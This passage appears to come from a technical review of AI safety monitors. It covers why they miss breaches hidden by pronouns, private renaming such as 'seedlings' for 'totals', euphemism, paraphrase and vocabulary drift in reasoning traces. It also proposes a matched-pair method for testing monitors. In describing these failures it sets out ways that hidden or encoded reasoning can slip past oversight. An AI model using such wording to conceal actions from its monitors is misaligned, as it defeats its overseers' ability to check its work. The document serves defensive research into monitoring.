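| RoBERTa, with longer training | 70.5% | 65% | 10% | 80% |

Precision is the share of flagged stories that are actually harmful. The paper also gives accuracy figures, but several are inconsistent with the number of stories, so detection rate and precision are safer to rely on.

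The jump from 14% to 80% is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows how little a monitor can detect from the alarming sentences alone. It doesn't show that coreference was necessary. The obvious control would be to search for the listed terms anywhere in the story. Okulska and Wiśnios say that earlier experiments found this inadequate, since the same terms also occur as innocent background, but they give no figures. Longformer detected as many harmful stories without chains. It raised more false alarms, but it had very little training data, and with only 34 harmful stories, the six-point gap in balanced accuracy is weak evidence that chains work better.

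Okulska and Wiśnios attribute most of the system's errors to the sentence classifier and say that complicated syntax broke the chains in only four missed stories. But a detection rate of 80% means that the system missed about seven harmful stories in total. If the four were among them, broken chains caused more than half of the misses.

### Dialogues that end in an indirect request

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested in *CoSafe* whether indirect references make chatbots more likely to answer harmful requests. They used GPT-4 to expand each of 1,400 direct requests, in 14 categories, into a short dialogue whose last question referred indirectly to something said earlier. They then used an automatic classifier to judge the answers of five small open models.

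| Model | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers after the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9% | 11.0% |

The rate rose for three models and fell for two. The dialogues added context as well as changing the wording of the request. Yu and colleagues suggest that this context sometimes helped a model give a safer answer, and that LLaMA3 simply refused more often. In 3 of the 50 dialogues they checked by hand, the final question had drifted from the original meaning or become milder. A test of indirect reference alone would keep the dialogue and change only whether the last question names its subject.

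They also tried a defence that resembles the procedure for monitors. They told two of the models to identify the references in the question, rewrite it and then answer. Harmful answers fell from 13.5% to 9.7% for ChatGLM3 and from 15.3% to 12.9% for Mistral. But a general instruction to answer safely reduced them slightly more, to 9.1% and 10.4%, and both instructions made the answers less helpful. The gain may therefore have come from extra caution rather than resolving references.

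The experiment is weak evidence about monitors, because a chatbot trained to be helpful can understand exactly what "a person with this condition" means and still answer. All five models are also several generations old.

### A record for the whole conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a monitor that keeps a record across an entire chat. After each turn, it calculates how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much the assistant has disclosed about each entity, and whether the assistant is refusing less often than before. A small neural network called CRA-Net combines these signals with a few other features into a risk score.

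The disclosure signal comes from a graph of the people, organisations and places in the assistant's replies. Each type of entity has a list of attributes, such as employer, role, location and schedule for a person, and more sensitive attributes have higher weights. In the version with a single person and equal weights, the signal is a³, where a is the share of the attributes disclosed so far. Disclosing three of six attributes gives 0.125, and disclosing five gives 0.58, so the signal rises steeply as the profile nears completion.

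This catches harm that no single reply contains, but it does little for indirect reference. The graph matches names exactly, except that it ignores capitalization and accepts aliases given in the conversation. It doesn't resolve pronouns, so in "Rosa is the gardener. Send her the totals", it doesn't connect the totals to Rosa. Mishra and colleagues say that builders can replace this step with a stronger method.

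For long sessions, they recommend limiting the graph to the riskiest and most recent entities. This would cause further trouble, because "Rosa is the gardener" carries almost no risk when the assistant writes it, so the graph would drop it early. One of the language models in the 2026 shared task had a similar registry, limited to 30 entities and favouring frequent and recent ones. It scored 54.9 on long extracts from French novels, compared with 80.2 for the best language model. The two systems also used different base models, so the registry may not explain the gap. It would be safer for a monitor to keep anything that a rule depends on, such as who holds which job, however long ago it came up.

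Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net on artificial conversations of eight user turns. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Monitor | Artificial conversations, original wording | Artificial conversations, paraphrased | Conversations derived from CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
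| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), full transcript | not reported | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), full transcript | not reported | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The paraphrased scores for the last two guards, and the CoSafe score for the second version of CRA-Net, come from an expanded test with five types of attack instead of three. Reading the whole transcript beat the record on every artificial test. When Mishra and colleagues trained the second version on four types of attack and tested it on the fifth, it averaged only 0.647.

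The last column uses conversations of equal length, which avoids a flaw in an earlier set derived from CoSafe, where the number of turns alone revealed which conversations were harmful. Mishra and colleagues describe the harmful conversations as human-authored and conclude that CRA-Net transfers from artificial text to real attacks. But GPT-4 wrote most of the CoSafe dialogues, while the harmless ones came from real users' chats, so a monitor could do well by recognising GPT-4's style.

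Despite a good AUROC, CRA-Net detected only 20.7% of the harmful CoSafe conversations at the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% and a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Both full-transcript guards are listed with a 100% false-alarm rate at the threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.997. This may be because a guard that produces only a few distinct scores can't be set to catch exactly 90% of them.

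In one type of artificial attack, a user collects facts about someone that are harmless individually but together identify or expose the person. A simple weighted sum of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.159 on this type of attack, so it usually scored harmless conversations higher than harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the entity graph. The harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names in them than in the harmful ones, which used invented people.

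The paper's own figures suggest a different cause, the drift signal. The score rose to 0.678 without the drift signal and fell to 0.000 without the entity signal. Drift was ranking the conversations backwards, and the entity signal was partly correcting it. The weakness the paper describes is still plausible, because a graph that relies on recognised names will partly measure how recognisable the names are. For an estate with a famous auditor and an obscure gardener, the graph would record the auditor in great detail even if the gardener was the one who mattered.

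### When a strong model can do without a record

These results support the objection that a separate record may only add mistakes, because a strong language model that reads the whole trace already tracks people and things internally. GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models, ranked every conversation in the artificial tests correctly without such a record. A coreference system that gets one link in six wrong is also unlikely to help a model that interprets the text more accurately.

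The objection is probably right for short traces. If the whole trace fits easily into the monitor's input, the best first step is to ask the monitor to name the recipient of each item before it applies the rule. This adds only one sentence to the prompt and leaves the original text in the monitor's input. The evidence for it is indirect. None of these tests used reasoning traces, and the artificial conversations were easy and were not designed around pronouns. Even in the CoSafe dialogues, an earlier turn may mention the harmful subject plainly, so a guard could flag the conversation without working out what the last question refers to.

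An explicit record helps when the monitor can't read everything well. Most of the guards Chen and colleagues tested missed more when inputs were long. An agent may also work for days or hand its task to another agent with a separate transcript. In these cases, a record that quotes the important earlier sentences can show the monitor what to reread.

Saving computing time is a weaker argument for this approach than it seems. In Mishra and colleagues' timings, updating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard 3 read the entire transcript in 84 milliseconds. By 128 turns, each update took 1.7 seconds, because their program recalculated the signals from the beginning every time. A better program would avoid that, but something still has to read the full text to resolve its references. The saving is larger when several lightweight monitors,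 each with its own rule, share one rewritten trace.

A record also makes errors easier to diagnose. If a monitor passes a breach and its record lists Dana as the recipient of the totals, the builder knows that the monitor misread the pronoun. If the record lists Rosa, the monitor read the trace correctly but misapplied the rule. These failures need different repairs, and the builder couldn't tell them apart from a bare verdict. A human reviewer can also check an entry such as "her = Rosa, the gardener, from sentence 1" in a few seconds.

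If a builder uses both methods, the monitor should judge the original text and the record separately and send disagreements to a stronger model or a person. If the record could override the original, a single wrong link could hide a breach. But no record will help with a name whose meaning the text never gives.

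## Recognising euphemism, renaming and paraphrase

A monitor that reads enough text can find the antecedent of most pronouns, but a euphemism such as "We had to let him go" usually has none. The monitor may also never see the antecedent of a private name if the assistant took the name from a file or another agent. In both cases, the monitor has to know how people use the expression or infer its meaning from its role in the sentence.

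Nearly all the evidence on recognising euphemism, renaming and paraphrase comes from online moderation, where people have long used substitute words for forbidden subjects. These results apply only partly to reasoning traces, because people online write for readers who share their vocabulary, whereas the main reader of a trace is the model that wrote it.

### Why word lists go out of date

The simplest way to give a monitor information about how words are used is to supply a list of known expressions. Such lists work poorly for moderators, as Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. Most substitutes are ordinary words with innocent uses, so a filter can't simply block them, and when moderators ban one, its users invent another.

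Coded terms also fall out of use. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but carry a second, often hateful message for a smaller group, and traced some of them through a century of speeches in the US Congress. A name from a 1988 campaign advertisement stopped working as a dog whistle soon after critics called the advertisement racist. The politicians who mentioned the name after that were more liberal than those who had mentioned it before, so a filter that still contained it would have started flagging the wrong people.

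Most methods for updating a list start from the terms already on it. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied Chinese Google Maps reviews whose writers had disguised their opinions, mostly with words that sound alike. They listed 100 coded expressions from a few dozen known examples, searched for other reviews containing them, checked the results by hand and added any new expressions to the list. They repeated this until the search produced nothing new, and ended up with 900 coded reviews containing 184 different expressions. This kind of search mainly finds new expressions that appear alongside known ones.

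In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested how well programs can find new dog whistles. They gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had it search for the rest. On three collections of 16,000 to 7 million posts, existing methods had F-scores of about 6% or less. Their own system looks for posts close in meaning to those that contain known terms, then uses a language model or a smaller classifier to help pick out suspicious phrases. It raised the scores by 2 to 20 points, but the scores were still low, so a person has to check the candidates.

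Expressions that someone has just made up are harder still to detect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*, simulated them by choosing 22 real euphemisms and keeping only 20 sentences with each in a corpus of more than 500,000 sentences. Four older methods found none of the 22. The new method found 53%, but only about one in 217 of the words it flagged was correct. The 76-fold improvement that Li and colleagues report is in precision, which was even lower before.

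### Inferring a meaning from the role of a word

If a word isn't on any list, the monitor can mask it and check which other words would fit. Suppose the assistant writes "The seedlings add up to 4,310 pounds". With "seedlings" masked, a language model will rank "totals" or "bills" far above any plant. The monitor can then compare how well the original word and a word from the rule fit the sentence. The probabilities in this table are invented, and both words are assumed to be equally common in general.

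| Sentence with the word masked | Probability of "totals" | Probability of "seedlings" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ add up to 4,310 pounds | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Water the ___ on Tuesday | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Rosa has the ___ now | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

If one word is more common than the other, the monitor should divide each word's probability by that word's overall frequency, because common words fit in more places.

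The sum of money is strong evidence that "seedlings" means the totals, while the sentence about watering is probably about real plants. "Rosa has the ___ now" describes the breach but provides no evidence either way. The monitor therefore has to decide which uses are literal and apply the meaning it inferred from one sentence to another. It can do this by keeping a record of people and things, with entries such as "seedlings = totals, probably".

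Zhu and colleagues automated this kind of inference for large collections of posts. They first trained a language model, BERT, on the posts themselves, so that it could learn which innocent words turn up in suspicious places. To find new euphemisms, their program then did the following:

1. It collected sentences that contained a known forbidden word and masked the word.
2. It discarded a sentence if none of the forbidden words was among the model's top five guesses for the gap, since almost anything would fit there.
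3. It ranked every word in the model's vocabulary by how well it fitted the remaining gaps overall.

In the last step, the weight of a candidate word c is the sum of its probabilities over the remaining sentences m:

weight(c) = Σ P(c | m)

To identify what a euphemism meant, they reversed the process and masked the euphemism wherever it occurred. They used one classifier to drop sentences on other subjects and another to predict which forbidden word belonged in each gap. They took the most frequent prediction as the euphemism's meaning.

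| Subject of the posts | Correct among the top 10 candidates | Correct among the top 100 | Right meaning ranked first | Right meaning by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sexuality | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the reference lists had gaps. When Zhu and colleagues checked ten of the supposed errors on drugs, they judged only five to be real errors. Precision for the top ten drug candidates fell to 30% when the uninformative sentences were not discarded.

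The method did much worse in a preliminary test on hate speech, where people used slurs loosely and interchangeably. Masking works best when a word stands for one definite thing, as a private name in a reasoning trace usually does. But the smallest of the three collections had about 311,000 posts, while an assistant may use a private name only three times, which is too few for BERT to learn much from. A current language model predicts how sentences continue far better than BERT, so it is more likely to work out what the name means, but none of these experiments tested one on reasoning traces.

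People can only disguise the surrounding sentence so far, because their readers still have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a point beyond which more disguise makes a text better at evading detectors, but most readers can't understand it. That limit may be weaker for a model writing notes to itself, because no other reader has to understand them.

### What language models recognise

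Modern monitors can often skip the masking and prompt a language model to explain an expression. Mendelsohn and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, using 12 differently worded prompts for each dog whistle. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret meaning, and 54.3% of the time when it did both. It also did better on terms from formal politics (56.0%) than on informal terms from the internet (29.4%), perhaps because journalists and academics have written more about the political terms.

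GPT-3 is very old, but the effect of the prompt is still relevant. Mendelsohn and colleagues also gave the model each term to explain, whereas a monitor has to find the term in a text itself.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested that with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, which are more recent, though no longer the best available. Two annotators marked every coded expression in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and found at least one in 44.8% of them. The models had to classify each post as containing coded expressions or not, and quote any they found. In one condition, the prompt also included a guide to 11 general ways of encoding meaning.

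The guide raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%, but Sonnet's only from 82.2% to 83.2%. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4's detection rate for coded posts rose from about 60% to 77%, and its false-alarm rate from about 7% to 10%. The kinds of encoding closest to euphemism and renaming were among the hardest for GPT-5.4.

| How the writer hid the meaning | Posts | Detected without the guide | Detected with the guide |
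|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an existing word or sign a new meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Described or hinted at the thing | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Used a metaphor or a related thing | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Used a nickname for a particular person or thing | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Changed the spelling | 151 | 80% | 94% |

Firoozfar and colleagues defined these categories themselves, so the comparison may favour their guide. But the annotators marked the coded expressions before assigning categories. The guide also helped all three models on 800 of the Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues labelled, where it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 58% to 70%.

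Two of the four older guides in the experiment made all three models less accurate on the English posts than they were with no guide. A model may treat a partial list of techniques as complete and overlook everything else. A builder who lists a few kinds of indirect wording in a monitor's prompt should check that the monitor hasn't become worse at detecting other kinds.

The English posts were also far richer in coded language than ordinary text, because half the sampling method looked for posts with likely terms. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%. In their own tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance, with a detection rate of 79% and a precision of 77%. If they ran it on the full collection, in which 11.6% of reviews were coded, its false-alarm rate was about 3%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.35%, the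 precision would be:

0.0035 × 0.79 / (0.0035 × 0.79 + 0.9965 × 0.031) ≈ 0.08

Eleven out of twelve flags would then be wrong. The real figure may be better, since the collection included many harmless reviews that looked coded, but a builder can't rely on a precision measured on a test set with such a high proportion of positive cases.

### Jargon, metaphor, fiction and the speech of a community

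The masking method detects words that are out of place, but people have many good reasons to use such words. A monitor could flag an auditor's instruction to "Apply a 10% haircut to the stock", which means to reduce its value. It could also flag the phrase "the accounts are blooming" in a report, or a story in which a character folds up the moon and posts it to her sister.

A builder can avoid many of these errors by making the monitor infer the unexpected word's likely meaning and count the word only if that meaning falls under the rule. "Haircut" means a reduction, and the estate has no rule about reductions. This doesn't help when the hidden meaning is on a forbidden subject but the purpose is innocent, as when someone quotes a dog whistle to explain it. *Beyond Surface Forms* also distinguishes how a writer hides a meaning from whether the message is harmful, and recommends leaving the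 judgment of harm to a separate model or a human reviewer.

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Wan and colleagues' two annotators disagreed mainly over whether a spelling was a deliberate code or ordinary dialect. A monitor that mistakes dialect for code will flag people for writing the way they speak. Mendelsohn and colleagues add that some people use coded language to escape censorship, and that marginalised groups may use it for their own safety.

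*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) measured the problem for reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted community has adopted as terms of pride or friendship. The study used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming its author belonged to that community. The study compared these labels with the judgements of four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer.

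The systems' agreement with the community ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (−0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). About 59% of the posts used the slur in its reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that rate, and only when the prompt explained reclaimed and derogatory usage. Nearly every system did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

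WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test was partly unfair to WildGuard, because its makers designed it for requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to translate its verdicts into their own categories. The models are also old. Still, platforms use general safety classifiers on posts, so this kind of error can get harmless posts removed.

Explaining the distinction in the prompt helped several models but made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, with its F1 for reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient towards reclaimed and derogatory uses alike. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real abuse. The models' explanations changed more clearly than their verdicts, but the explanations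 drew heavily on the definitions in the prompt. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that a monitor understood the text.

A monitor of reasoning traces would raise the equivalent false alarms for users whose tasks make the model write this way, such as novelists, people in specialised trades and dialect speakers. A builder can check this by measuring the false-alarm rate separately on harmless traces from each group.

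### Giving texts with the same meaning the same verdict

A monitor should give the same verdict on "Send Rosa the totals" and "Let Rosa know what the columns add up to". If its verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, and the builder knows this without having labelled either text. Suppose a builder collects many pairs of texts with the same meaning, and the monitor's verdicts differ on a share f of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one error, so:

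error rate ≥ f/2

A monitor that gives conflicting verdicts on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong on at least 10% of the texts. But a monitor with no conflicting verdicts can still be wrong, for example if it passes every text or always interprets "seedlings" as plants.

A system can also measure consistency while it runs. SFCoT, a step-by-step monitor by Pan and colleagues, does this for borderline steps. About 23% of the steps in their test went through this check. Without it, 36 of the 195 attack prompts got an unsafe response, compared with 24 with it. Pan and colleagues call this a relative decrease of 49.9%, but going from 36 to 24 is a decrease of one third.

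When the system cut off suspicious steps instead of rewriting them, 27 prompts got an unsafe response, so most of the gain came from the check rather than the rewriting. Rewriting mainly preserved answer quality, which a language model rated 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.1 when the system cut steps off.

If a monitor's scores vary across rewordings of the same text, that is a sign that it is reacting to wording. This check is useful for a euphemism that some rewordings replace with a plainer term, but it fails for pronouns and for private names such as "the seedlings".

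Both uses of consistency depend on rewordings that keep the meaning, and language models don't always produce them. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini systematically made sensitive text milder when asked to paraphrase it. If a paraphrase turns a definite instruction into a vague suggestion, a monitor may be correct to change its verdict. A person should therefore check a sample of the pairs before anyone uses them to measure a monitor.

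### Rewriting the trace as a defence

Some researchers have proposed paraphrasing the trace, so that the model has to continue from wording it didn't produce. As Schulz describes it, a separate language model that isn't trained during the process rewrites the trace before the reasoning model continues or answers. If the trace hides information in arbitrary details, such as the choice between two synonyms, the rewrite will probably scramble it. If the wording has drifted so far from ordinary language that the paraphraser can't interpret it, the rewrite will lose part of the meaning and the reasoning model will do worse on its task. During training, this drop in performance pushes the reasoning model back towards wording that the paraphraser can interpret.

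The defence has limits even against hidden codes, because a model trained with a paraphraser may learn codes that survive paraphrasing. Schulz cites an experiment in which two language models learned such codes under enough training pressure. Schulz therefore suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, this is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on a hidden code. Another option is to train with one paraphraser and use a very different one afterwards.

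Neither the defence nor the performance test is much help against euphemism. A faithful rewrite of "We had to let him go" might be "We were forced to part ways with him", which has the same meaning but is still a euphemism. The rewrite preserves the information the model uses, so performance stays the same and the test detects no problem.

Paraphrasing a private name helps the monitor only if the paraphraser works out what the name refers to. If it keeps the word "seedlings", the monitor is no better off. If it writes "young plants", it may confuse the assistant, but the monitor gets an even more convincing sentence about gardening. If it writes "Rosa has the totals", it has already solved the monitor's problem. A builder who wants this needs a rewriter that resolves references, because an ordinary paraphraser may even soften the text, as GPT-4o-mini did.

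A model that detects changes to its trace might behave differently, which would make the defence's results hard to interpret. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open reasoning models could detect such changes on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. They altered half the traces, for instance by paraphrasing the first half of the reasoning, deleting the second half or inserting an irrelevant step.

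The models were no better than chance at telling altered traces from originals, and usually only a little better when warned that someone might have altered the traces. When Napa and colleagues told them that one step had been paraphrased and asked which, their accuracy was in the low single digits. They were much better at finding an irrelevant inserted step, with accuracies between 42.5% and 89.5%. The leading closed models may be better at noticing paraphrase, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because their developers don't let outsiders edit the trace.

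### Vocabulary that changes during training

A trace can also contain strange words that aren't meant to disguise anything. Because the reward depends mainly on the final answer, a model's wording can drift away from the human writing it first learned from. Schulz compares this to how the languages of isolated populations diverge.

The clearest documented case is OpenAI's o3. According to Schulz, a 2025 evaluation by Schoen and colleagues found that o3's traces used unusual terms in non-standard ways, forming a dialect that can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek's developers trained their reasoning model to keep its language consistent, which suggests that its traces were not consistent without that training. Schulz wrote in October 2025 that models had not shown encoded reasoning to any significant degree unless instructed or trained to. o3's unusual wording is therefore weak evidence of an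 intention to hide anything.

When a model uses a word whose meaning has drifted, a monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a breach. If the model habitually writes "bury" to mean "save to the archive", the monitor may flag "Bury the totals before the audit" in a compliant trace. If the model writes "tidy" to mean "delete", the monitor may pass a serious breach.

Unlike a private name, the odd words that come from drift recur across many of the same model's traces. A builder can therefore collect thousands of traces, mask an unusual word wherever it occurs and see what would fit, much as Zhu and colleagues did with forum posts. People can check the results against what the model did next and add them to a glossary in the monitor's prompt. The glossary will go out of date whenever the developer trains a new version of the model.

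Schulz also proposes a translator that turns drifted reasoning into plain language for the monitor. Developers would train the translator separately from the reasoning model, so it wouldn't be under the same pressure to drift. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check that such a translation is accurate and not merely plausible, and a translator trained without examples of "tidy" meaning "delete" will translate it as "tidy".

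## Testing a monitor on indirect wording

A glossary, a translator or a record of people and things is worth adding to a monitor only if the monitor then catches breaches it would otherwise miss. An ordinary test set can't show this, because its harmful texts differ in subject, length and severity as well as wording. Even CoSafe, whose dialogues end in an indirect request, added context as well as changing the wording. A matched pair avoids this problem because its two texts differ only in the feature under test. For example, one has "Rosa" where the other has "her". If the monitor's verdicts differ, that feature is the most likely cause.

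### Building the pairs

The test takes six steps:

1. Collect breaches of a rule that the monitor catches when the text names everyone and everything.
2. Write further versions of each breach, changing one form of reference at a time.
3. Vary the distance between the indirect reference and its antecedent.
4. Give every version a harmless twin with the same pronouns and vocabulary.
5. Have people confirm that each version still has its original meaning.
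6. Run the monitor on all the texts and compare its verdicts pair by pair.

The rule can be as harmless as the estate's. The test measures whether the monitor connects an expression with what it refers to, so dangerous content would add little. A builder can also publish harmless texts for others to check. For a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, the builder can start from labelled examples in public benchmarks instead.

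The first step matters because a miss on "Send her the totals" is informative only if the monitor would have caught the same breach in plain words. But a monitor flags some texts by luck and would pass them if a few words changed. If the builder keeps 200 flagged cases and counts how many the monitor still catches in indirect wording, some of the drop will come from cases it would also have missed in a different direct wording. The builder should therefore write a second direct wording of each case and pair that one with the indirect version.

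Every version of a case can open with the same lines and differ only in the last sentence. The shared opening could be "Rosa is the gardener and drives the green van. Tom is the auditor and drives the red one. Call the totals the seedlings."

| Version | Last sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | Send Rosa, the gardener, the totals |
| Name only | Send Rosa the totals |
| Pronoun | Send her the totals |
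| Description | Send the driver of the green van the totals |
| Private name | Send Rosa, the gardener, the seedlings |
| Paraphrase | Let Rosa, the gardener, know what the columns add up to |

The pronoun version removes both Rosa's name and her job from the sentence, so the test also includes a name-only version. If the monitor does as badly with "Send Rosa the totals" as with "Send her the totals", it is failing to connect Rosa with her job, and better pronoun resolution won't help.

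Two forms of indirect wording don't fit this scheme. A test of euphemisms needs a rule about something people prefer not to name, such as dismissing staff. A plan spread over several passages has no single sentence to swap, so its direct version should add the missing link at the end, as in "Leave the blue folder with the totals on the bench for Rosa, the gardener".

In the harmless twin of each text, Rosa is the auditor and Tom is the gardener. The pronoun version and its twin contain exactly the same words, so a monitor that reacts to the nickname, or to indirect wording in general, flags both or neither. The totals should go to Tom in half of the cases, because otherwise a monitor could learn that texts with a female gardener are harmful.

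To vary the distance, the builder moves harmless filler from before the opening to between the opening and the last sentence. The total length stays the same, so a lower detection rate at long distances can't be due to length. The filler must not mention another woman, or "her" becomes ambiguous. The direct version gets the same filler in the same places. Its last sentence contains all the information needed for detection, so if its detection rate also falls, something other than reference is causing the drop. For a monitor that reads overlapping windows, the test should include one distance shorter than the overlap, one between the overlap and the window length, and one longer than the window.

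### Confirming that the meaning survived

The monitor is right to pass a rewritten breach that no longer breaks the rule. If rewriting changes the meaning as often as it did for CoSafe's final questions, even a perfect monitor could appear to miss 6% of the indirect versions.

Two people should read each text and say who gets what and whether that breaks the rule. Each reader should see only one version of a case, because someone who has just read "Send Rosa, the gardener, the totals" will easily understand "her" in another version. The builder keeps a case only if the readers get every version and every twin right, and records how many cases failed for each form. If readers reject half of the descriptions, the remaining ones are probably the easiest.

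The builder should also finalize the wording of the test examples before running the monitor. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on monitors that look for bad intentions, considers human labels the best available standard for judging these monitors. It warns that examples altered to get past such a monitor tend to become ambiguous and unconvincing. Missing an example like that is poor evidence that the monitor failed.

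Texts that readers find ambiguous are still useful as a separate set, in which the right answer is "cannot tell". Xu gave language models exchanges that didn't show whether a customer's data had leaked, and offered "cannot tell" as an answer. The models chose it only 12.6% of the time on average, and none chose it more than 24% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, in very different ways. A small Llama model approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless exchanges. These models are old and the exchanges were artificial, but a builder should know whether a monitor tends to approve or block a text when it can't tell who "her" refers to.

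### Counting the pairs

Suppose a builder screens a batch of cases, keeps 200 and runs the monitor on a fresh direct version and a pronoun version of each. These figures are invented:

| | Flags the pronoun version | Passes the pronoun version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the direct version | 145 | 35 | 180 |
| Passes the direct version | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The detection rate falls 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%. If the builder had reused the screening result, in which the monitor flagged all 200, the drop would have appeared to be 25 points.

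To find the uncertainty, give each pair a score of 1 if the monitor catches only the direct version, −1 if it catches only the pronoun version, and 0 if its verdicts agree. The drop is the average score. With b = 35, c = 5 and n = 200:

drop = (b − c)/n = 30/200 = 15 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √35.5/200 ≈ 3.0 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 9 to 21 points. If the builder had treated the paired texts as two separate samples of 200, the interval would have been about 8 to 22 points. With separate samples, the builder would need about 313 texts of each kind to get the narrower interval.

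The totals alone don't determine the interval, because 180 and 150 can arise in several ways.

| Caught only when direct | Caught only with the pronoun | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 to 20 points |
| 35 | 5 | 9 to 21 points |
| 50 | 20 | 7 to 23 points |

The three rows also describe different monitors. In the first, whenever the verdicts on a pair differ, the monitor misses the pronoun version. In the last, the verdicts differ on 70 of the 200 pairs, and in 20 of those the monitor catches only the pronoun version. That monitor may be reacting to any change of wording. The builder can check by comparing its verdicts on two direct wordings of each case. If those also differ on dozens of pairs, the monitor is unstable, and resolving pronouns would fix only part of the problem.

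A sign test checks whether chance could explain the drop, using only the 40 pairs with different verdicts. If pronouns made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur about 1.4 times in a million.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the builder makes ten pairs from each of 20 templates by changing the names. With m pairs per template and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the interval widens to about 4 to 26 points. Reused templates also inflate the scores of monitors trained on them. Mishra and colleagues generated their first 1,200 artificial conversations from 75 templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. When GPT-4o-mini added eight paraphrases of each template, the standard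 CRA-Net no longer scored near-perfectly.

The number of pairs a builder needs depends mostly on the size of the drop they want to detect. If the verdicts differ on a fifth of the pairs, about 60 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 15 points, but a drop of 5 points takes about 620. Testing five forms at three distances means making 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the forms did any harm, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level, so the builder should choose the main comparison in advance.

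### Holding false alarms fixed

A builder can always raise the detection rate by making the monitor flag more of everything. Suppose the monitor in the example flags 5% of the harmless twins of the pronoun versions. Its balanced accuracy on those texts is (75% + 95%)/2, or 85%. The builder then adds an instruction to be careful with pronouns, and the monitor catches 180 of the pronoun versions instead of 150. If it now also flags 20% of the twins, its balanced accuracy is (90% + 80%)/2, which is still 85%. The monitor flags more texts but is no better at telling the pronoun versions from their harmless twins.

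To compare detection rates fairly, the builder should have the monitor give a score rather than a yes or no, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of harmless texts. The builder should use harmless texts that aren't in the test to set this threshold. If a monitor can't give a useful score, the builder has to report, for every condition, both its detection rate and the share of harmless texts it flags.

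The false alarm rate can also differ between direct and indirect wording. Suppose that at the current threshold, the monitor flags 5% of the harmless direct twins but only 2% of the harmless pronoun twins. It may be giving lower scores to all texts in which a pronoun replaces the name and job, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose also that a lower threshold raises the false alarm rate on the pronoun twins to 5%, and the monitor then catches 160 of the pronoun breaches. In that case, 5 of the 15 points lost came from the lower scores, and the other 10 came from a reduced ability to distinguish breaches from harmless texts. A deployed monitor usually has one threshold for all texts, so its users experience the full 15-point drop.

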